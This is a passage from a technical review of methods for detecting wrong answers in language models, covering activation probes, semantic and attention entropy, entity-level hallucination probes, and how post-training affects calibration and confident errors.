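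These probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. To check that the probes measured the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave the model passages containing the answers to trivia questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, even though its training data included no prompts with passages.

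One of the best results, on the biomedical question set BioASQ, is probably due to the format of the questions. Many are yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have only a few meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could score well just by recognising that format.

Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as ordinary correctness probes on the datasets they were trained on. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probes did better by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than sampling ten answers and computing the semantic entropy directly. They probably share semantic entropy's main weakness, missing wrong answers that the model gives every time.

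Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why semantic entropy probes transfer better to new datasets than correctness probes. Semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so it may be easier to find in the activations than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model. Alternatively, correctness probes may learn which topics the model gets wrong in one dataset, which doesn't help on another.

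### How widely the model spreads its attention

Probes can also use the attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which mix information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measure how spread out these weights are:

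H = −ln Σⱼ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the weight on token j. If a head puts all its weight on one token, H is zero. If it divides the weight equally between four tokens, H is ln 4, or 1.39. This is a variant of the usual entropy formula that gives more influence to the largest weights. The method averages H over the question or the answer, which gives one number per head, and fits a logistic regression to those numbers.

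Ostmeier and colleagues' method, which measures how spread out the attention is, reached an average AUROC of 0.88 across five models and three question-answering datasets. Lookback Lens, a similar method that measures where the attention goes, reached 0.86. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other two, the averages fell to 0.76 and 0.70, respectively.

They offer an explanation based on training. In theory, training updates change diffuse attention patterns more than concentrated ones, and average attention entropy fell during one small model's training. Diffuse attention might therefore mean the model is handling something it hasn't learned well. But they present this as motivation rather than proof, and it doesn't fully explain why more diffuse attention predicts a wrong answer in some heads and a right one in others.

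### Finding wrong names and dates in long answers

A single score for a whole answer is of limited use when the answer has fifty correct details and three wrong ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect wrong entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes it. An entity occupies a few specific tokens, so a probe can flag it immediately, whereas a claim may take a whole sentence.

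To get the labels, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers on topics such as medicine, law and the lives of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence on each one. An entity counted as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or couldn't confirm it.

These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In another test, the researchers put 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the correct entities.

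Labelling whole entities creates a difficulty for training. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but all the tokens have the label "hallucinated". An ordinary loss would push the probe to give a high score to "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (loss summed over all tokens) + ω × (loss on the highest-scoring token of each entity)

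The second part is the span-maximum loss. Suppose the phrase has four tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary loss is about 7.0, mostly because of the three low scores. The span-maximum loss is 0.1, because one high score is enough to flag the entity. If the date were correct, the same 0.9 would give a loss of 2.3, so the probe has to give every token in a correct entity a low score. Training starts with ω at 0, which gives the probe feedback on every token, and gradually raises ω to 1.

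The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact and HealthBench have long answers, TriviaQA has short answers, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The probes' training data included no HealthBench prompts or MATH problems.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
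| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On long answers, the linear probe performs far better than both kinds of entropy, probably because a long answer can continue in many correct ways. After "She also worked with", several names might be correct, so the entropy is high even if every name the model is likely to produce is right. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because the researchers adapted it to long text by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity.

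The gap is narrower on short questions, and it reverses for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with token entropy reaching 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe 0.92. The test was also easier than usual, because it included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

The comparison favours the probe on the long answers because it was trained on labels from the same system that graded them. It may have learned some of that system's mistakes and scored higher by repeating them, while the entropy scores weren't trained on those labels. But this can't explain the results on MATH, where the grade depended on the final answer to each problem, so the probe seems to pick up something more general than the labelling system's mistakes.

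Asking a model to check its own answers worked much less well on long answers than on TriviaQA. Obeso and colleagues asked both Llama models whether individual sentences from their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

Probes for long answers also need long answers in their training data. Probes trained only on short questions scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, regardless of how many short questions were used. Training on long texts lowered scores on short questions by less than 0.05.

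Even a good entity probe will miss some kinds of error. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may name a real academy and a real year but connect them to the wrong person. The labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in these cases, but the method isn't designed to catch such errors.

### What happens when the probe stops the answer

The best scores in the table come from probes trained together with LoRA adapters, which also change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the adapters without a constraint cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original token probabilities kept MMLU accuracy at 71.2% and the AUROC at 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe. This is a good compromise, but training adapters still counts as retraining.

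Obeso and colleagues used this version, with the penalty, to test whether a probe can make a model more reliable. Llama-3.3-70B answered hard factual questions from SimpleQA. If the probe scored any token above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

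For every 100 questions, the original system gave about 21 right answers and 55 wrong ones. With the probe it gave about 10 of each, so the probe removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues likewise estimate that a meaningful cut in hallucinations loses about half of the correct answers, and they call the approach impractical for users who expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

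The trade-off is this harsh because an AUROC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. On long texts, the best probes caught about 70% of the hallucinated entities at a false positive rate of 10%. In a long answer with 100 entities, 20 of them wrong, such a probe would flag 14 of the wrong ones, miss 6, and also flag 8 of the 80 correct ones. Highlighting those 22 flagged entities for a reader to check could be useful, but a system that stopped at the first flag would rarely finish a long answer. A linear probe, which does follow the rule, caught 65% on LongFact with Llama-3.3-70B.

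### Transfer between models

A probe trained for one model can also check what another model writes. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters for five models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested each probe on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B.

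The probe stays attached to its own model, which processes the other model's text and produces its own activations. Using a probe this way doesn't mean that its weights w can be copied to another model. It requires an extra pass through a second model but leaves the model that wrote the text unchanged. The no-retraining rule would then allow the adapters, since they affect only the model that does the checking.

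The result also makes it less likely that these probes mainly detect the writing model's doubt, because the activations come from a different model. The probes may instead detect whether a statement fits what the reading model has learned, or whether it is the sort of detail that models often invent. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better, and that text from larger models was harder to check. Both findings would make sense if the reading model's knowledge mattered, although the probes on larger models may also have done better because they had more adapter weights to train.

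### Transfer between datasets

Applying a probe to question sets it was not trained on is a harder test, and the results conflict. Bhatnagar and colleagues report good transfer for small neural networks trained on activations from a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained each probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the other three. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the activations came from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when they also covered the answer.

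Two other studies found weaker transfer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They suspected that ordinary probes learn shortcuts. For example, if the right answers in a dataset are usually short, a probe can do well by measuring length.

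To block such shortcuts, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word fits. "True" fits a right answer, and "False" fits a wrong one. The four combinations of answer and word are equally common in the training data. Knowing that an answer is short no longer helps on its own, because the added word fits only half of the short answers. The table compares this method with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

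| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | match or mismatch | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | right or wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | match or mismatch | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | match or mismatch | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

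The new labels improved five of the six results on unfamiliar datasets. They also lowered the TriviaQA scores for Gemma and Llama, as expected if the ordinary probes had been using shortcuts there. But the two methods also use different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

More basically, the new labels may not block shortcuts. These probes are small neural networks that can respond to combinations of features, so they could learn that a short answer followed by "True" is a match and a short answer followed by "False" isn't. That would bring back the length shortcut, a possibility Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Linear probes can't easily combine answer length with the word that follows themselves, and they did worse in most of the tests.

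Bhatnagar and colleagues may have gotten different results partly because their models had 7 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion. Grading probably matters too. Bhatnagar and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers, whereas Bhandari and colleagues compared strings, which counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Such requests were common on PopQA. And three of the four datasets in the more successful study consist of short, open factual questions, so moving between those three is a fairly small change.

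On code, some probes failed completely. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". The models' judgements were only 57% to 74% accurate, with working and failing programs weighted equally. The researchers tried to predict when a judgement was right using a linear probe.

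The probe reached an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.83 for gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, both probes fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The probability of the "Yes" or "No" token scored 0.55 and 0.60 on BigCodeBench without any training on labelled errors. Transfer isn't the only problem, because even a gpt-oss-20b probe trained on BigCodeBench scored just 0.51 on new problems from that set.

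Changing the programming language reduced performance less. When Campos and colleagues trained probes on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested them on another, the average score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.77 to 0.67 for gpt-oss. The probes still did better than token probability, which scored 0.64 and 0.54 respectively.

They also tried restricting the probe to activations that control the judgement. They searched for six directions along which copying the activation values from one program to another also copied the "Yes" or "No". For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions kept an AUROC of 0.73 in a new language. For gpt-oss, it scored 0.65, no better than the ordinary probe.

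### Does a probe read the answer or the question?

A probe can have a high AUROC even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones to the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine work for the easy problem but only one works for the hard problem. A score that marks every program for the hard problem as risky would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs. Among programs for the same problem, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

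Campos and colleagues found a milder version of this when they predicted whether the programs themselves worked. These predictions transferred better than those about judgements. But in a new programming language, the methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs and only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Much of what the methods had learned was which problems were hard. This helps in deciding which problems need a stronger model or more testing, but is little help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

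Factual questions also contain clues to their difficulty. Ostmeier and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.74, using only its attention over the question before it wrote anything. That score could reflect either the model's knowledge of the subject or features of the question that any simple text classifier would detect.

To separate these explanations, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares probes on the activations with classifiers that use only the question's words, length, subject and any year it mentions. The year matters because many test sets combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on such a set by learning that questions about 2025 usually get wrong answers. Kazei therefore added obscure questions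 about older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

On this test, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy to the best classifier without activations. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than that classifier. The comparison is strict because the classifier was also given each question's difficulty category. Without this comparison, though, the probe would have looked much better than it was.

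On a balanced sample of PopQA questions, activations added about 25 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the gap. Llama's probes also kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when they were transferred between three datasets. For Qwen and Gemma, that advantage fell sharply.

Kazei suggests that post-training may be responsible. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training could have made Llama 3's activations encode whether it can answer a question correctly, but other differences are hard to rule out with only three model families. Llama also had the best transfer to PopQA in experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, which fits Kazei's suggestion.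 The results for attention-head entropy fit it less well, because probes for Qwen3 models averaged about 0.80 on unfamiliar datasets and those for Llama models only 0.68.

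## When is a model confident and wrong?

Some wrong answers have high token probabilities and appear in every sample, so they look reliable by the scores described so far. How many there are depends partly on the model's training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model and can greatly change its token probabilities.

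### What post-training does to token probabilities

Pre-training pushes a base model towards calibrated probabilities. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose a certain context continues with "A" 70% of the time and with "B" otherwise. If the model gives "A" a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

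If a model assigns probability p to answers that are correct 70% of the time, its expected log loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At p = 0.95 it is 0.93, so training to minimize it corrects the overconfidence. Much of post-training has other objectives, such as producing answers that people prefer, which don't depend on accurate probabilities.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training had made the model's calibration worse. It covered only that model and didn't examine how the spread of probabilities had changed. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers. The models answered each question in four multiple-choice sets with a single letter, and the probability of that letter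 served as the confidence.

In most model families, instruction tuning increased the calibration error. On almost every question, many tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single answer letter, whether or not it was the right one. Mistral's models were an exception. The error was also larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on factual recall.

Someone who looks only at ECE can miss such uniform confidence, because ECE is low whenever the confidence is close to the overall accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore plotted the confidences as well as averaging the errors.

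The reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning, and their final probabilities were as extreme as those of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options at length, and their calibration was often as good as a base model's or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the providers haven't published enough detail to check.

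In a reasoning model, the letter's probability is computed after the reasoning, so it may not reflect how much the answer varies between attempts. For example, a model might conclude "B" in seven of ten attempts and give its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 every time. A single attempt that concludes "B" would then show 99% confidence, even though 30% of attempts reach a different answer.

Sampling several attempts can reveal this disagreement. In a second experiment with 685,000 long answers, the share of attempts that agreed on the final answer was the only well-calibrated score of four. The others were the model's stated confidence, P(True), and a token score designed to ignore differences in wording. This result extends Nakkiran and colleagues' finding for short answers to long reasoning. Getting a calibrated score this way takes a lot of compute, since the test used ten attempts per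 prompt and answers on the hardest dataset averaged about 2,400 tokens.

### When all the answers become alike

Agreement between samples helps only if a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that post-training can remove much of this variation. For the main test, Liu drew ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy was zero on all of those questions, so its AUROC there was 0.5, while token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603.

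The 40% figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method, which compares pairs of adjacent characters, gave 40%, while grouping by embeddings gave 79%. On a subset of 200 questions, the usual entailment test put all ten answers in one group for only 6% to 9% of questions. The share also fell from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions when the limit on answer length rose from 40 to 200 tokens.

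The comparison with a base model is more convincing because it uses the same clustering method for both. On the 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 distinct answers out of ten, and the post-trained version averaged 3.6. The share of questions with only one distinct answer rose from 1% to 28.5%. Liu didn't compare how well the two versions' scores detected errors, so the base model's greater variety isn't necessarily more useful.

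Liu followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through two stages of training to find which one was responsible. The first, instruction tuning, trains a model on example responses. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

| Stage | Average token entropy | Standard deviation of entropy | Distinct answers out of ten | Questions with one distinct answer |
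|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 nats | 0.312 | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.055 nats | 0.302 | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| After DPO | 0.776 nats | 0.179 | 8.01 | 4.0% |

Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO. The token entropies support this, since they fell most at the DPO stage and also moved into a much narrower range. But the number of distinct answers fell by about the same amount at each stage. In another family, Tülu 3, the fully trained model gave a single distinct answer on only 0.5% of questions. The details of the training recipe therefore seem to matter more than whether it includes DPO.

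### Why rescaling doesn't find more errors

A narrow range of entropies makes for bad calibration, but this is easy to repair. Liu used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled answers and converts a confidence score s into a probability:

p = σ(a · s + b)

Rescaling the token entropy cut the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.182 to 0.021. But the AUROC stayed at only 0.599, because rescaling leaves the answers in the same order.

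When the ranking is this weak, Platt scaling mostly moves every probability towards the overall accuracy. The model got 54.6% of the questions right, so a system that assigned 54.6% to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.546 × 0.454, or 0.248. The rescaled entropy scored 0.247. Its probabilities were calibrated but almost useless for picking out the wrong answers. Calibration maps are still useful for setting thresholds when the underlying score ranks answers well.

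The weak overall ranking also hid a difference between topics. In half of TruthfulQA's 24 categories, higher entropy went with wrong answers, as it should, with an AUROC of 0.658. In the other half the AUROC was 0.395, so the model was typically more certain when it was wrong. A single increasing curve can't correct both halves because it keeps the answers in the same order. A separate curve for each category could reverse the order where needed, but it would require enough labelled answers in each category. These groups had fewer than 170 answers each.

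On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, maximum token entropy did much better, with an AUROC of 0.724. Response length did better still, at 0.849, and adding entropy to length barely improved the result.

### Tuning can also improve calibration

Post-training sometimes improves calibration. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, which the models had to sort into 60 categories such as setting an alarm. Among eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning worsened calibration in five and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

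One possible reason is that tuning made the models better at the task. If a model's confidence stays at 0.8 while its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, it becomes better calibrated only because it is more accurate. The confidence measure was also approximate, because it used the probability of the whole generated label. Longer labels therefore tended to get lower confidence, and the models could generate text that wasn't a valid label.

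The results are still evidence against assuming that a base model is better calibrated than its tuned version, as are Müller and colleagues' results for Mistral. We can't infer much about ranking from either finding, however. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test whether the scores could be used to decide which answers to withhold, so a tuned model with a lower ECE might be no better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

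### Why reinforcement learning raises confidence in wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can work directly against calibrated probabilities. Take the earlier example, where "A" is right 70% of the time, and suppose training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A model that answers "A" with probability p gets an average reward of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.70 at p = 1. It is highest when the model always answers "A", although the model will then be wrong 30% of the time and show no sign of doubt. Real training usually stops short of this extreme but still pushes the model toward it.

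Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) observed the effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*). GRPO is a common method that samples several solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. A solution with an above-average reward has a positive advantage, and training makes its tokens more probable. Jin and colleagues found that these tokens were the main cause of the fall in entropy, because raising the probability of an already likely token takes probability away from the alternatives.

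Before the training, right solutions generally had higher average token probabilities than wrong ones. Afterwards, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. This is probably because right and wrong solutions share many words and steps. When training makes a step more probable because it worked on one problem, the model also takes that step more confidently on a problem where it doesn't work.

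Calibration worsened as entropy fell. Jin and colleagues repeated the training with an extra term that either penalised or rewarded high entropy. Penalising it increased the overconfidence and narrowed the gap further, while rewarding it reduced both problems.

Performance can improve without a loss of entropy, though. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the term to keep entropy near its original level, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still rose and ended higher than in the run without the term. Less varied training data and certain limits on the size of each update also made entropy fall further, so differences like these could explain why Müller and colleagues saw such different results between providers. Developers can preserve more of the uncertainty signal during training, but someone who deploys a finished model can only use the signal that remains.

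Liu cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning increased token entropy but made the final answers less varied. A model trained this way may word its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A confident wrong answer is easiest to explain when the model has learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) tests for a stranger case, in which the model is certain of a wrong answer even though it can give the right one.

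Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and was counted as knowing the answer only if it was right every time. It then answered the questions it knew again, with different text before the question, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. A wrong answer in this second round counted as an error despite knowledge.

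A larger follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, added more ordinary prompts, including plain requests for accuracy, and even these caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

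Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the cut-off T that gave the lowest total of

(wrong answers above T) + (right answers below T)

Both studies fitted the cut-off, T, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The natural mix contains far more right answers, so fitting T on it would have lowered the cut-off and counted more errors as certain. Even with the stricter cut-off, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were certain in *HACK*, and 10% to 40% in the earlier study. Multiplying the highest rate of such errors in *HACK* by the highest share that were certain gives about 6% of the questions a model knows, and most combinations would give much less.

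Instruction tuning made Mistral-7B more confident when it was wrong. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A cut-off that worked for the base model would therefore let through many more of the tuned model's errors.

Six right answers are good evidence that a model knows something, but not proof. As a check, Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations on right and wrong answers, and added it to the activations while the model was answering. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model seemed to know, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never gotten right. The gap supports their classification, although most errors remained in both groups. Some of the switches from right to wrong answers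 may also have happened because the knowledge test showed the model three example questions and the later prompts showed only one.

When Simhi and colleagues compared different prompts, the errors a model made with high certainty overlapped more than its other errors did, which suggests they aren't random noise. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average overlap was 41%, against 14% for randomly chosen errors.

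Abstaining when certainty is low misses confident errors by definition. In *HACK*, certainty-based methods caught many errors overall but far fewer of the confident ones. Linear probes did better, catching confident errors almost as well as the rest. Adding extra examples of confident errors to a probe's training data gave the best results, 1% to 5% better than existing methods. A probe trained under one prompt lost less than 5% in performance under the others, though each test stayed within one dataset.

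### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, one mistake can make a model confident in the next. Suppose a biography names the wrong university. The model may then give a high probability to a sentence saying the person studied under a professor there, because it follows naturally from the earlier text, even though the two never met.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested this in July with four Qwen3 models. The study checked the claims in the models' long answers against the web and computed semantic entropy for each unsupported claim. It then compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those directly after it.

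| Model | Semantic entropy of first errors | Semantic entropy of following errors | First errors | Following errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

The errors that followed had 28% to 34% lower entropy, so a fixed threshold would miss more of them. They were also nearly four times as common overall, though the smallest model accounts for much of that. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were about twice as common. The comparison shows that a fixed threshold is risky, but it doesn't show that semantic entropy has stopped ranking claims correctly, because it leaves out correct claims, which might also have lower entropy in the same part of an answer.

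Chakrabarti explains the drop by comparing each model with a stronger one. For a possible next token, the disagreement is

δ = ln p_M − ln p_O

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the stronger model's. Averaged over the tokens that the model might write, the squared disagreement has two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the square of the average disagreement, and the second measures how much the disagreement varies from token to token. Neither can be computed from the model's own probabilities alone. At the start of an unsupported claim, token entropy and both kinds of disagreement rose together. Entropy then fell halfway back in less than one token, whereas the disagreement took three to five tokens. The model's own probabilities soon looked normal again, while the stronger model still assigned the text a low probability.

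An unsupported claim was also more likely after another unsupported claim. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. To reduce the influence of hard topics, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both kinds of claims. Difficulty can still vary within an answer, since a person's early life may be more obscure than their career, so earlier mistakes may not explain all of the clustering.

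Larger models made fewer errors, although the paper's title could suggest the opposite. On LongFact++, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, the estimated share of unsupported claims from Qwen3-32B rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end. For Qwen3-0.6B, it rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy declined more over the answer.

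### Can a model learn to predict its own mistakes?

One possible way to catch the confident errors that a model's probabilities miss is to train a model to recognise them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tried this with ten small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). They added adapters and a linear probe to each model and trained it to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option in each multiple-choice question. The adapted models could no longer answer questions, but a service could keep its original model unchanged and run the adapted one as a separate checker.

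At first glance the training worked very well. The untrained models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), and the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics outside the training set. But on most datasets, the predictions followed a different quantity more closely. Yax and colleagues call it output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy over the answer options and M is the number of options. It is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if the probability is spread evenly.

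Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The study defines the model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives the right option, so its accuracy is 0.96 if the first option is right and 0.02 if the second is. Its consistency is 0.85 either way, so a predictor that follows consistency will be confident in both cases.

On medical questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though the model chose the same wrong option almost every time on many questions. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

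Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic problems were all fairly similar, while the medical test covered whole specialties missing from the training set. When they tested the arithmetic predictors on medical and science questions, their predictions also switched to tracking consistency. A predictor can learn which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong when the questions are close to its training data, but further away it relies on how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

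The finding helps explain why probes trained on correctness often do badly on new datasets, and why Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes transferred better. It also means good results on unfamiliar questions may come from a signal that token probabilities already provide. The study covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning, so longer answers might give a predictor more information.

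### Which errors stay hidden

A score that uses only a model's output probabilities must give the same result whenever those probabilities are the same. Even in a perfectly calibrated model, if a correct answer and a wrong one have the same probabilities, no entropy score, threshold or rescaling can distinguish them, and neither can more samples from the same prompt.

Methods that compare sampled answers also miss any error the model repeats in every sample. Token entropy is worth checking for those errors, although Liu's AUROC of 0.603 suggests it will catch only some of them.

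A probe may detect a confident error when the activations contain information that the output doesn't. This seems to be true of the errors in *HACK* that a model makes even though it can give the right answer under another prompt. A probe can also learn that a model is often wrong about a particular subject, if the probe's training data covered that subject. A false belief about a subject outside that data fits neither case, and Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model.

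Detecting those errors takes information from outside the model, such as a document or a search result. Liu compared the model's answers with TruthfulQA's reference answers and reached an AUROC of 0.678 in the categories where token entropy had failed. A live service doesn't have reference answers, so it would have to find its own evidence and would probably detect errors less well.

A second model can also serve as an outside check. In *HACK*, different models' errors overlapped by only 9% to 16% on questions whose answers both models knew. However, two models may well share a popular misconception, because they learned from much of the same text. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust a weaker one's token choices at risky points, which reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. But the stronger model had to process every token, and anyone with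 enough compute for that could consider letting it write the answer instead.

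## How does a score become a decision to answer or abstain?

An operator can have a score that ranks answers well and still not know which ones to withhold. An average token entropy of 0.4 nats might correspond to 95% accuracy for one model and 60% for another. To act on the score, the operator needs labelled answers to measure how often the model is right at each score level, and some idea of how much harm a mistake would do.

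### From a score to a probability

A calibration map turns a score into the probability that an answer is right. The operator fits it to graded answers without changing the model's weights, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The usual choices are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which differ in what they assume about the model's mistakes.

Temperature scaling fits only the softmax temperature, T, to make the correct options in the labelled set as probable as possible. Fitting one number takes few labels, but the method assumes that the model's confidence is too high by the same factor on every question. Changing T doesn't change which option ranks first, so it can't change accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

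Changing the temperature can, however, change how questions rank by their top probability. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has a top option at 0.62 and four others at 0.095 each. The second looks slightly safer to answer. At a temperature of T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.39, and the first looks much safer.

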